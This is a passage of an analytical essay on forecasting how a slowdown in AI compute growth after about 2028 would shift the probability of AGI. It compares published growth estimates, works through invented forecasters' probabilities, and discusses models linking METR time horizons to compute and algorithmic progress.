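The five-year delay is probably somewhat too long. $15 billion and $1 trillion are only 1.8 orders of magnitude apart, so one extra year per order of magnitude would delay the cluster by less than two years. Epoch AI gets five years because it lets delays accumulate, but it acknowledges that lead times might lengthen only half as fast. Spending has also sped up since the article appeared. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the amount in 2025.

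Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives the lowest growth rate. Measured in gigawatts, annual growth in world AI compute falls from 3.4-fold historically to 2.2-fold today and 1.25-fold by 2031, when capacity reaches about 370 GW, up from 30 GW at the start of 2026. If chips do a third more calculation per watt each year, computing power grows about 2.9-fold a year today, which agrees with Epoch AI's threefold figure, and about 1.7-fold in 2031.

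That figure is low partly because of the choice of curve. The AI Futures Project's forecast stopped at 300 GW in 2030, and the draft reached 373 GW in 2031 by extending it with a logistic curve, which always levels off. The group also cut its own forecast for 2030 from the 435 GW it predicted in 2025 to 300 GW, which is better evidence that expectations have fallen.

The table converts the estimates to computing power, using improvements of 1.4-fold per dollar and 1.33-fold per watt each year.

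| Estimate | Stated growth per year | Unit | Growth in computing power | Years for another 2,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov, flat spending | 1.4-fold | Computing power | 1.4-fold | 23 |
| Nesov and the commenter | 1.55-fold | Computing power | 1.55-fold | 17 |
| 80,000 Hours | 1.5-fold | Computing power | 1.56-fold | 17 |
| Europe 2031, for 2031 | 1.25-fold | Gigawatts | 1.66-fold | 15 |
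| Epoch AI, average for 2025–2035 | 1.5-fold | Dollars | 2.1-fold | 10 |

Epoch AI's rate is higher partly because it averages over the fast years before the slowdown. The other estimates are not all independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. 80,000 Hours cites the chip analyst Dylan Patel and the AI Futures Project for its 20%, and Europe 2031 relies on the same two sources. Nesov's estimate deserves more weight than its place in the table suggests, because he worked from budgets and reached a figure close to the estimates based on factories.

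Doubling compute every year would be hard to sustain through the 2030s. With chips improving 1.4-fold a year, spending would have to grow 1.43-fold a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $6 trillion in 2032 and $35 trillion in 2037, around a third of today's world output. If compute grew 1.55-fold a year instead, spending would have to rise only about 11% a year. Twofold growth, the top of the objection's range, could therefore last a few years at most, unless AI has already made the economy much larger.

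### How gradually the stock would slow

Most of these rates describe new chips or new systems, and the stock's growth takes several years to adjust to them. Suppose the stock and the computing power of the chips sold each year have both been growing 2.5-fold a year, and growth in chip output then drops suddenly. If nobody retires any chips, the stock grows as follows.

| Growth in chip output after the drop | Stock growth, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Total over five years |
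|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.60-fold | 1.38-fold | 1.27-fold | 1.18-fold | 4-fold |
| 1.4-fold a year | 1.84-fold | 1.64-fold | 1.55-fold | 1.46-fold | 10-fold |
| 1.56-fold a year | 1.94-fold | 1.75-fold | 1.67-fold | 1.60-fold | 15-fold |

Retiring old chips would change little at first, because after years of 2.5-fold annual growth, chips more than five years old make up only about 1% of the stock.

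This makes a sudden stall in the compute stock unlikely. For the stock to stop growing, companies would have to buy only enough chips to replace old ones, and it would keep growing for years even if sales stayed flat. Epoch AI also sees no reason to expect an abrupt halt in 2029. Growth in the compute used for the largest training runs could slow more abruptly than growth in the stock, though, because developers prefer to train on the newest machines, and the supply of those depends on current sales.

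### What could break a smooth taper

Forecasters have seen a slowdown in this data before, but it gave little indication of where growth would settle. In 2022 a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, suggested that a slowdown might already have begun. Epoch AI also found slower growth among large models in a February 2022 paper. When it re-examined the question with a new definition of frontier models, it again found strong evidence that growth had slowed at some point in the previous decade. Growth then settled at four- to fivefold a year instead of continuing to fall, and the training compute of the five leading models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020.

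Nesov accepted 1.55-fold growth only as a long-run average. He predicted a crash in the early 2030s, in which many AI companies fail, followed by faster investment from a lower base. The chips already in use would survive a crash, so if chip output in the example above halved for two years, the stock would still grow 1.30-fold in the first year and 1.23-fold in the second. But the largest training runs need a company willing to pay for them, and they might not grow at all for a while. In that case, a forecaster who used the average rate would overestimate progress in the early 2030s.

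AI revenue could counter the slowdown in compute growth. 80,000 Hours notes that TSMC has spent $150 billion on capital investment in the last five years, which is little compared with the trillions that AI might earn. Electricity is also a small fraction of the cost of running AI, so data centre owners could pay two or three times as much for it.

Suppliers have started to respond. Shilov (2026), in *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, reported that ASML expected demand to exceed its supply in 2027 and 2028. According to Radar Digital's *ASML expects insufficient capacity for chips in 2027 and 2028* (2026), the company was considering raising its 2028 production by more than the planned 30%, and customers were already discussing orders for 2029 and 2030. An expansion of this size would loosen the limit Todd describes but would not restore fourfold growth. It would also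 take time. Epoch AI estimates that a chip factory needs about two years to order new equipment, install it and reach full output.

The case for a slower taper concerns chip progress. Nesov, the commenter and Todd all assume that chips keep improving 1.2- to 1.4-fold a year after spending slows. Another commenter on Nesov's essay doubted this because chip companies pay for research out of sales. If sales stop growing, so do research budgets, and each improvement tends to need more research than the last. Nesov answered that performance per dollar has kept improving even though growth in transistors per chip has mostly stopped. He added that wider adoption of AI should keep spending rising for many years even if AI doesn't improve much.

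The evidence on this is inconclusive because the trend in performance per dollar was measured while spending was rising rapidly. The gains were also uneven. Epoch AI found almost no improvement from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly a doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If spending stopped growing and chips stopped improving, chip output would follow the flat path in the table, and within three years the stock would be growing more slowly than the 1.3-fold minimum assumed in the objection.

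## A hard stall, a taper and continued growth compared in numbers

This example compares the possible paths using an invented forecaster and invented probabilities. At the start of 2027, she gives an 80% probability that AGI will require up to ten OOMs more training compute than developers have used so far. She spreads this evenly, with 8 percentage points on each OOM. The other 20% covers higher requirements, including the possibility that no amount of compute is enough.

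She leaves out algorithmic progress, so every OOM has to come from more compute, and she assumes that developers build AGI as soon as they have enough compute. Training compute grows fourfold a year from 2027 to 2029, which adds 1.8 OOMs and uses up 14 of her points. From the start of 2030, it grows at one of five constant rates.

| Growth per year from 2030 | Annual probability in the 2030s | Total for the 2030s | Total for the 2030s, given no AGI by 2030 | Year when total probability reaches 50% |
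|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 4.8% | 48% | 56% | 2037 |
| 2-fold | 2.4% | 24% | 28% | 2044 |
| 1.5-fold | 1.4% | 14% | 16% | 2055 |
| 1.3-fold | 0.9% | 9% | 11% | 2069 |
| None (hard stall) | 0% | 0% | 0% | Never |

A taper to twofold growth falls halfway between continued growth and a hard stall. A taper to 1.3-fold growth is much closer to the stall, adding 9 percentage points to the probability of AGI in the 2030s, compared with 48 for continued growth. Most published estimates of compute growth in the 2030s lie between 1.4-fold and 1.7-fold, which would add 12 to 18 points over the decade.

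The fourfold path works as a benchmark even for readers who don't expect it to happen. Its annual probability of AGI, 4.8%, is the same as for 2027 to 2029, so the first column gives the size of the predicted drop on each path.

Her 8 points per OOM are an assumption, but forecasters have given similar numbers. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) asked what people could have built with 2020 algorithms and a trillion times more computing power, such as a model the size of a human brain trained on 30,000 video games, or a simulation of evolution that selects for intelligence. He gave a 90% chance of transformative AI within five years in that scenario, and he read Cotra's forecast as implying about 50%. Spread evenly over the twelve OOMs, these probabilities come to 7.5 and 4.2 points per OOM.

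With 4.2 points per OOM, the annual probabilities in the table would be about half as large, and the dates would change a lot. Kokotajlo estimated that raising Cotra's 50% to 80% would bring her median forward by about ten years, to around 2040. Slowing growth from twofold to 1.5-fold moves the 50% date in the table by about as much.

### How much of the probability moves to later years

On the fourfold path, the 2030s get 48 points because compute grows about a millionfold in that decade. On a slower path, the same points accumulate by the time compute has grown by the same amount. The next table shows how many points have accumulated by the start of each decade.

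| Growth per year from 2030 | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2060 | By 2070 | All 48 points by about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 48 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 2040 |
| 2-fold | 24 | 48 | 48 | 48 | 2050 |
| 1.5-fold | 14 | 28 | 42 | 48 | 2064 |
| 1.3-fold | 9 | 18 | 27 | 36 | 2083 |
| None (hard stall) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |

At twofold growth, half of the 48 points stay in the 2030s and half move to the 2040s. This is close to what the objection describes, since the delayed probability arrives only a decade late. At 1.3-fold growth, 39 points leave the 2030s and arrive at about 9 points per decade until the 2080s. Someone planning a career, or a government planning for the next 20 years, would lose little by treating most of those 39 points as gone.

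Slower growth also has to last if it is to delay the probability rather than remove it. Compute would have to grow 1.3-fold a year, roughly the pace of Moore's law in its heyday, for another 53 years to increase a millionfold. If growth stopped in 2050, 18 of the 48 points of probability would have arrived and the other 30 never would.

The twofold path requires compute to double every year for 20 years, but spending could probably support only a few years of doubling unless AI had made the economy much larger. If compute doubled every year until 2035 and then grew 1.5-fold a year, 19 of the 48 points would fall in the 2030s, and the last would arrive in 2060.

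The example also assumes that an OOM added in 2050 has the same chance of being enough as one added in 2028. Nesov gave a reason to doubt this in *Slowdown After 2028*. Developers increasingly train sparse models, which save compute by using only part of the network for each token, or word fragment, but need more data. He estimated that a very sparse model trained with the compute of 2028 would ideally read about 1,400 trillion tokens. Developers might have only 100 trillion usable tokens, so they would have to repeat each one 14 times. In experiments on smaller datasets, repeating text about five times worked nearly as well as using fresh text, but the benefit of further repetition faded. Nesov therefore expected the 2,000-fold increase in compute between 2028 and 2050 to improve pretraining less than the 2,000-fold increase before 2028.

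Todd disagrees with Nesov about data. 80,000 Hours describes how a model can attempt 100,000 mathematics problems and developers can train its successor on the correct solutions, which "largely solves the data bottleneck". Progress in mathematics since 2025 supports him, at least for fields where answers are easy to check. A forecaster who sides with Nesov should move some of her 80 points to requirements beyond the tenth OOM, where a slowdown is more likely to eliminate the probability altogether.

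### The delay rule

The dates in both tables follow from one rule. Suppose that fourfold growth would reach the compute requirement T years after 2030. The distance left in 2030 is then T × log 4 OOMs, and developers growing their compute by a factor of g each year cross it in:

Time from 2030 to AGI = T × log 4 ÷ log g

The remaining time stretches by a factor of 2 at twofold growth, 3.4 at 1.5-fold and 5.3 at 1.3-fold. The delay is the stretched time minus T, so it is proportional to how far away AGI was when growth slowed.

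| Time left at 4-fold growth | Delay at 2-fold | Delay at 1.5-fold | Delay at 1.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 year | 2.4 years | 4.3 years |
| 3 years | 3 years | 7 years | 13 years |
| 5 years | 5 years | 12 years | 21 years |
| 10 years | 10 years | 24 years | 43 years |

Nesov applies the same rule, with a stretch of about 3.8, to forecast that the next 2,000-fold increase will take 22 to 23 years. Todd, at 80,000 Hours, expects a smaller stretch. He thinks two years of progress would take three to five years if compute grows only about 50% a year. The rule gives nearly seven years for compute alone, so his figure makes sense only if algorithms keep improving fairly fast.

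Since the delay is proportional to the progress still needed, a slowdown delays AGI only slightly if it is already close. A commenter in a forum discussion of Situational Awareness made this argument. Aschenbrenner had projected AGI by 2027. The commenter supposed that it would take one more generation of models, which would put it in 2029 at the existing pace, and that companies couldn't increase their investment after 2028. The commenter attributed about 40% of the growth in effective compute to investment, 40% to algorithms and 20% to Moore's law. Without growth in investment, the pace would roughly halve, so the last year of progress would take two years and AGI would arrive in 2030 instead of 2029.

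The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that AGI is only one year's growth past the slowdown. In the worked example, fewer than 5 of the 86 points the forecaster has left in 2030 lie within one year of fourfold growth. For the 48 points that continued growth would put in the 2030s, the average delay is 5 years at twofold growth and 21 years at 1.3-fold growth.

Another participant in the same discussion described how AI could look close to AGI but still need far more compute. Companies might build a system that can do many routine jobs just as they run out of chips and power, while a system that can do AI research needs another two or three orders of magnitude of compute. Closing that gap would take three to five years if compute grew fourfold a year, or 11 to 17 years if it grew 1.5-fold a year.

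More detailed models also produce longer delays for more distant milestones. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) forecast the length of software task that AI agents can complete, as measured by METR. They assume that algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth. In their model, the logarithm of task length grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length.

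They then used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, under which growth falls behind the old trend from about 2028. Agents that complete month-long tasks half the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and agents that complete them 80% of the time arrive seven years late. Whitfill and colleagues explain that the less reliable agents are closer, so a larger share of the remaining progress happens while compute is still growing fast. If growth slowed in a single step, delays of four and seven years would mean that the 80% milestone needed nearly twice as much further progress at that point as the 50% milestone.

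Those dates already look too late, because Whitfill and colleagues started from the old seven-month doubling time instead of the four months seen since 2024. 80,000 Hours reports that by September 2026 models could do three-hour tasks at 80% reliability. Month-long tasks are about six doublings away, so at four months per doubling models would reach them in 2028. A slowdown that began in 2030 would then not delay that milestone, which shows how sensitive the delay is to how far away the milestone is.

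The AI Futures Project has found short delays for the same reason. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. When they allowed for slower growth in compute and the research workforce, the transition ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The slower growth delayed the start by more than half a year and the end by about a year, as the rule implies.

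Their group has since moved its forecasts even earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, assuming no large deliberate slowdown. A company with this system would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. If they are right, a taper beginning around 2030 can delay at most the other 35–65% of their probability. On their view, the annual probability would still drop a lot, because most of the probability would have come before the slowdown.

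### A bell curve in place of the even spread

A second invented forecaster uses a bell curve centred four OOMs above the compute available at the start of 2027, with a standard deviation of three OOMs. About 9% of the curve lies below the starting point. She discards that part, since developers have already used that much compute without getting AGI, and scales up the rest. This gives a 16% chance that AGI arrives between 2027 and 2029, close to the 14% in the first example.

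With this curve, the conditional annual probability reaches 8% just before growth slows. The table shows the rate at a given moment, so the probability over a whole calendar year differs slightly.

| Growth per year from 2030 | Conditional annual probability just after the change | At the start of 2040 | Time to return to 8% | Total for the 2030s, given no AGI by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 8.0% | 35% | No drop | 87% |
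| 2-fold | 4.0% | 9.8% | 7 years | 49% |
| 1.5-fold | 2.3% | 4.2% | 26 years | 27% |
| 1.3-fold | 1.5% | 2.2% | 64 years | 17% |

When the slowdown begins, the chance of reaching AGI, given that it has not been reached yet, is about 13% per additional OOM of compute. This chance rises as developers approach the peak of the curve, and doubles after another 2.2 OOMs. At twofold annual growth, developers cover that distance in about seven years, and the doubled chance per OOM then offsets the halved number of OOMs per year. At 1.3-fold growth, they need 19 years, over which the conditional annual probability doubles from only 1.5% to 3%.

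With the even spread, recovery at twofold growth takes almost 18 years. Recovery comes sooner with the bell curve because it puts 11 to 15 points on each of the first few OOMs after the slowdown, compared with 8 for the even spread.

This recovery supports the objection when the taper is mild. Someone who reached 2037 on the twofold path, having learned only that the compute used so far was not enough, would think AGI as likely in the coming year as it had seemed just before the slowdown. But although 8% is a recovery relative to 2030, the conditional annual probability would have been about 26% by 2037 if compute had kept growing fourfold.

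Estimated from the start of 2027, the annual probability of AGI falls from 6.7% just before the slowdown to 3.4% at twofold growth. It then recovers only partly, to 4.4% around 2037, when compute reaches the centre of the curve, and declines from there.

### A decline spread over five years

Compute growth is unlikely to change on the first day of 2030, even if the largest training runs slow faster than the compute stock. So suppose instead that the number of OOMs added per year falls in a straight line, from 0.60 at the start of 2030 to its final level at the start of 2035. With the original even spread, the annual probabilities become:

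| Final growth per year | 2030 | 2032 | 2034 | From 2035 | Total for the 2030s | Total with a sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.6% | 3.6% | 2.6% | 2.4% | 30% | 24% |
| 1.5-fold | 4.5% | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.4% | 23% | 14% |
| 1.3-fold | 4.4% | 2.9% | 1.3% | 0.9% | 19% | 9% |
| None | 4.3% | 2.4% | 0.5% | 0% | 12% | 0% |

On the twofold path, the sharp fall in 2030 disappears, and the annual probability never drops by more than about half a percentage point from one year to the next. But from 2035 it is as low as it is with a sudden change.

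Under the taper, developers add as much compute by 2035 as they would with two and a half more years of fourfold annual growth followed by a sudden slowdown. This adds 6 percentage points to the probability of AGI if growth settles at twofold a year, and about 10 if it settles at 1.3-fold. Continued growth would have put 48 percentage points of that probability in the 2030s. After a sudden slowdown, the last of these would arrive in 2050 at twofold growth and in 2083 at 1.3-fold. The taper moves those dates up to 2047 and 2072.

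If compute growth gradually falls to zero, it adds 12 points in the 2030s, compared with 9 if it suddenly changes to 1.3-fold and stays there. The speed of the slowdown can therefore matter as much in that decade as whether growth eventually stops. After 2035 the order reverses, because the path with no growth adds nothing while 1.3-fold growth keeps adding 9 points a decade.

The number of extra points depends on when the decline begins. If the same five-year decline started in mid-2027, so that its midpoint fell at the start of 2030, the total probability by 2040 would be the same as with a sudden change, but some of it would move from the late 2020s to the early 2030s. 80,000 Hours expects growth to start slowing after 2028, which would give the forecaster only some of the extra points.

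AI progress may also take time to respond to slower compute growth. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032. The commenter's reasons were that companies need time to learn how to use much larger training runs, and that researchers can keep finding improvements for a while with the machines they already have. If progress kept its old pace for two or three years after compute slowed, this would add about as many further percentage points to the probability of AGI in the 2030s as the five-year decline adds. Because the commenter's reasons concern algorithms as well as compute, a calculation with fixed algorithms can only show how large the effect of such a lag would be.

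The gradual decline has its largest effect on the forecaster with the bell curve. If growth settles at twofold, her conditional annual probability never falls below the 8% it had at the start of 2030. It rises to about 9.4% in 2032, falls to 8.1% by 2035 and then rises again, because compute approaches the peak of her curve while growth is still fairly fast. If growth settles at a lower rate, her conditional annual probability does drop, reaching 4.4% by 2035 at 1.5-fold growth and 2.7% at 1.3-fold. Even on the twofold path, the annual probability judged from the start of 2027 falls by about a third, from 6.7% to 4.4%.

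## Whether algorithmic progress slows along with compute

The worked examples held algorithms fixed, so every order of magnitude (OOM) had to come from more compute. In practice, effective compute grows by 1.08 OOMs a year, and almost half of that growth (0.48 OOMs) comes from algorithms.

Suppose compute growth falls from fourfold to 1.3-fold a year. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, effective compute grows by 0.59 orders of magnitude a year, 45% less than before. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as compute, effective compute grows by 0.20 orders of magnitude a year, 81% less than before. The annual probability of AGI falls by the same percentages for a forecaster who spreads her probability evenly over orders of magnitude of effective compute.

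| Growth in compute per year | Fall if algorithms keep improving 3-fold | Fall if algorithms slow in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 28% | 50% |
| 1.5-fold | 39% | 71% |
| 1.3-fold | 45% | 81% |
| None (hard stall) | 56% | 100% |

The annual probability of AGI depends little on whether compute growth tapers to 1.3-fold or stops, as long as algorithmic progress keeps its pace. But if algorithmic progress slows in proportion to compute growth, only continued compute growth keeps that probability above zero.

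### The equation behind a proportional slowdown

Researchers test new algorithms by running experiments, which use the same scarce chips as training. Whitfill and colleagues, who forecast long delays before AI can do month-long software tasks, therefore built a model in which algorithmic progress slows in proportion to growth in compute.

They forecast METR's *time horizon*, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of mostly software tasks, then ran models on the same tasks.

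The first equation in the model links the horizon to effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the gain from algorithms. F can be almost any smooth function. The second equation comes from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute a company uses for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiment compute speeds up research. At λ = 1, doubling experiment compute doubles the speed of research. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as algorithms improve.

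Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. This rate is steady only if the top and the bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If algorithms improve faster than that, the difficulty of finding ideas outgrows the supply of experiments and progress slows. If they improve more slowly, progress speeds up. Algorithmic progress therefore settles at:

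OOMs per year from algorithms = (λ ÷ β) × OOMs per year of experiment compute

Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments keep fixed shares of a company's research compute, so that both grow at the same rate. The horizon grows as follows:

OOMs per year of horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × OOMs per year of compute

γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Since horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been constant over that period. If it stays constant, horizon growth will remain proportional to compute growth, as the forecast assumes.

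Threefold algorithmic progress a year alongside fourfold compute growth implies that λ ÷ β is about 0.79. At that ratio, if compute grew 1.3-fold a year, algorithms would eventually improve only 1.23-fold a year.

If compute grew 50% a year and algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, an advance as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about eight and a half years instead of 2.5. Todd's 2025 figure of over 14 years would require algorithms to stop improving.

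### What the Llama and Qwen test can show

The model predicts that for any fixed algorithm, the logarithm of the horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope for every algorithm. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of language models whose members differ in size but share nearly the same training methods. They measured the Llama models' horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred others from benchmark scores.

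This gave 30 data points. They fitted one slope to all of them, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation, but the trend levelled off among the largest models.

One possible reason was that Meta had trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which is inefficient for the large ones. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same prediction error. After this adjustment, the shared slope explained 94.9% of the variation over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The slope was 0.454, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

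They describe this evidence as consistent with their theory rather than decisive, partly because it comes from only two model families. A more basic limit is that the test holds algorithms fixed by design. It can support the claim that horizons rise steadily with compute, but it can't show whether algorithms improve more slowly when companies have less compute for experiments, so that part of the argument rests on the second equation alone.

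The levelling-off may also be real. A fitted curve that allows γ to fall as compute grows explained 97.2% of the variation and raised the predicted delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven. If returns to compute are diminishing in this way, the main forecast understates the delays.

They also used the slope to infer the pace of algorithmic progress. The horizon had grown faster than training compute alone could explain, and they attributed the rest of the growth to algorithms. Their estimate was 3.5-fold progress a year, close to 80,000 Hours' threefold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

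### A horizon trend that is no longer steady

Whitfill and colleagues took their seven-month doubling time from 2019–2025 data. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated recent models' horizons on a larger set of tasks and still found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period, although a straight line fit the points slightly less well. A single line through seven years of data doesn't show the speedup since 2024. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

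This is a problem for the derivation, which depends on the horizon growing at a constant rate. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows 3.3-fold a year. With a slope of 0.454, effective compute must then grow about 14-fold a year, close to the usual estimate of 12-fold. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, effective compute would have to grow about 160-fold a year. Algorithms would then have to improve 40-fold a year if training compute still grows fourfold.

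Algorithms may not be improving that fast, since the slope itself could have changed. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the slope from models trained without much reinforcement learning on reasoning, and compute used for reinforcement learning might lengthen horizons more than compute used for pretraining. In either case, something other than growth in total compute has sped up progress, and the likely explanations have opposite implications for the 2030s.

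If the gain comes from reinforcement learning's rising share of training compute, it is temporary. The essay *METR Time Horizons* gave this explanation and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable part of compute spending. Progress would then fall back towards the older trend at about the time compute growth slows, adding to the effect of that slowdown. If the gain comes from AI systems doing AI research, it could continue or grow, and would offset some of the slowdown in compute growth.

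Reinforcement learning already uses most of the training compute for leading models, and Kinniment and colleagues saw no return to the older trend. This is evidence against the first explanation, but it is weak because a doubling time averages over a period in which reinforcement learning's share was still rising. Capabilities are also getting harder to measure, as the full title of their paper says.

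### Algorithms would keep improving for a while after a stall

Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress adjusts immediately to slower compute growth. Their reason is that it gets halfway to its new steady rate within months when compute grows very fast. They expect the adjustment to take slightly longer when compute slows, but in their equation the time to get halfway is inversely proportional to the growth rate of compute. At λ = 1, it is six months if compute grows fourfold a year and 2.6 years if compute grows 1.3-fold a year.

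A hard stall is the simplest example of what happens in between. At λ = 1, A^β grows in proportion to the total compute ever used for experiments. When experiment compute has been growing fourfold a year, that total equals about 0.72 years of experiments at the current rate. Suppose a company stops adding chips but keeps all its existing ones busy. After a year, the total is 1.72 years' worth, or 2.4 times what it was. Raising 2.4 to the power of 0.79 gives an algorithmic gain of about twofold.

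In the second year the total rises from 1.72 to 2.72 years' worth, and algorithms improve 1.4-fold. In the fifth year they improve 1.2-fold. Over ten years of a hard stall, better algorithms alone increase effective compute about 8.5-fold, which would have taken about ten months at the old pace of twelvefold a year.

The next table extends the illustration to a taper, assuming that experiment compute grew fourfold a year before the slowdown and grows at the same rate as training compute afterward.

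| Growth in compute after the slowdown | Algorithmic gain in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.4-fold | 2.0-fold | 1.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 1.3-fold | 2.1-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold |
| None (hard stall) | 2.0-fold | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold | None |

At 1.3-fold growth, the OOMs of effective compute added per year are 59% lower than before the slowdown in the first year, 78% lower in the fifth, and eventually 81% lower. The drop is still large, but it takes several years to reach its full size even if compute growth slows suddenly.

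The adjustment would take longer if research depends less on compute. The commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* who expected progress to lag behind compute also guessed, with low confidence, that the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve if companies immediately stopped adding both compute and staff. The commenter expected this delay partly because companies would learn to make better use of the people and machines they already had.

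In the equation, algorithmic progress takes 0.72/λ years to halve after a hard stall, so the commenter's guess corresponds to a λ between about 0.24 and 0.36. If λ is 0.3, a tenfold increase in experiment compute makes research only twice as fast. For the long-run ratio of 0.79 to hold, β must be lower too, which means that the difficulty of finding new ideas rises more slowly.

The table below compares this slower adjustment with the other cases. It shows the OOMs of effective compute added in the ten years after the slowdown, as a share of what twelvefold annual growth would have added.

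| Growth in compute | Algorithms keep improving 3-fold | Equation with λ = 0.3 | Equation with λ = 1 | Algorithms slow at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 72% | 57% | 52% | 50% |
| 1.5-fold | 61% | 40% | 33% | 29% |
| 1.3-fold | 55% | 32% | 24% | 19% |
| None (hard stall) | 44% | 17% | 9% | 0% |

If the probability of AGI is spread evenly over effective compute, these are also the shares of the decade's probability that remain. A lag before algorithmic progress slows adds the most probability when compute growth slows most. At 1.3-fold growth with λ = 0.3, nearly a third of the decade's probability remains, compared with less than a fifth if algorithmic progress slows at once. At twofold growth, the lag adds at most 7 percentage points.

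### Improvements that depend on scale

A lag of this kind depends on algorithmic progress consisting of discoveries that researchers can keep making with the machines they have. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives reasons to doubt that. Much of the measured gain might come from a few changes in method that save more compute in larger training runs. Developers who adopt such a change once will measure a growing gain from algorithms every year just because their training runs get bigger.

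The part of algorithmic progress that depends on scale would slow as soon as growth in training compute did. If half of today's 0.48 OOMs a year depends on scale and the other half continues unchanged, slowing compute growth to 1.3-fold a year would reduce effective compute growth by 63%, to 0.40 OOMs a year. If none of the progress depended on scale, the reduction would be 45%.

Epoch AI also suspects that better training data accounts for most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress. It reports that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of the pace of that progress by nearly an order of magnitude. A compute slowdown might affect data less than it affects new architectures, since companies can pay experts to write data. But companies also use a lot of compute to generate and filter it.

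Scale can also matter for discovering algorithmic improvements. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* asks whether the most important improvements show up in small models. If they do, researchers can find them with little compute, and a company whose compute has stopped growing could keep making progress by running many small experiments. If some ideas show their value only in very large training runs, the company could test few of them at a time and might never test those that need a larger run than its compute allows.

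### More researchers could soften the drop

The second equation treats experiment compute as the only input to research, which would be reasonable if companies always had more ideas than they could test. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, giving them about two-thirds of the weight and compute the rest. They put the growth of OpenAI's staff at 1.6-fold a year. If compute growth halves but hiring continues, growth in the time horizon falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

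Researchers make so little difference there because they affect only the algorithms, while more compute allows both larger training runs and more experiments. The number of researchers also grows much more slowly than compute.

Continued hiring matters more if compute growth slows further. Suppose researchers have the same two-thirds weight, and that their 1.6-fold growth and fourfold compute growth together produce threefold algorithmic progress. If compute growth falls to 1.3-fold while hiring continues, the orders of magnitude of effective compute added per year eventually fall by about two-thirds instead of four-fifths.

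But hiring can't continue at that rate. A staff that grows 1.6-fold a year multiplies 110-fold in a decade, which would take OpenAI from the 3,000 employees it had in March 2025 to about 330,000. Not all of them would be researchers, but people who can do this work are much scarcer than employees in general. Whitfill and colleagues also point out that companies pay for researchers and compute from the same investment, so hiring would probably slow when compute did. If the number of researchers stopped growing, the long-run fall in this example would be 84%.

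### AI research by AI

AI systems could replace the missing researchers. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out by assumption, because their equation has no term for labour, human or AI. They say their forecast holds only until compute stops being the main limit on research or AI systems can speed up their own improvement without more compute.

Some evidence suggests that AI labour is already speeding up progress. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to three times as fast, and that AI doing AI research was probably responsible for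 most of the acceleration. METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The assessment covers only one company, during a period when its compute was still growing fast.

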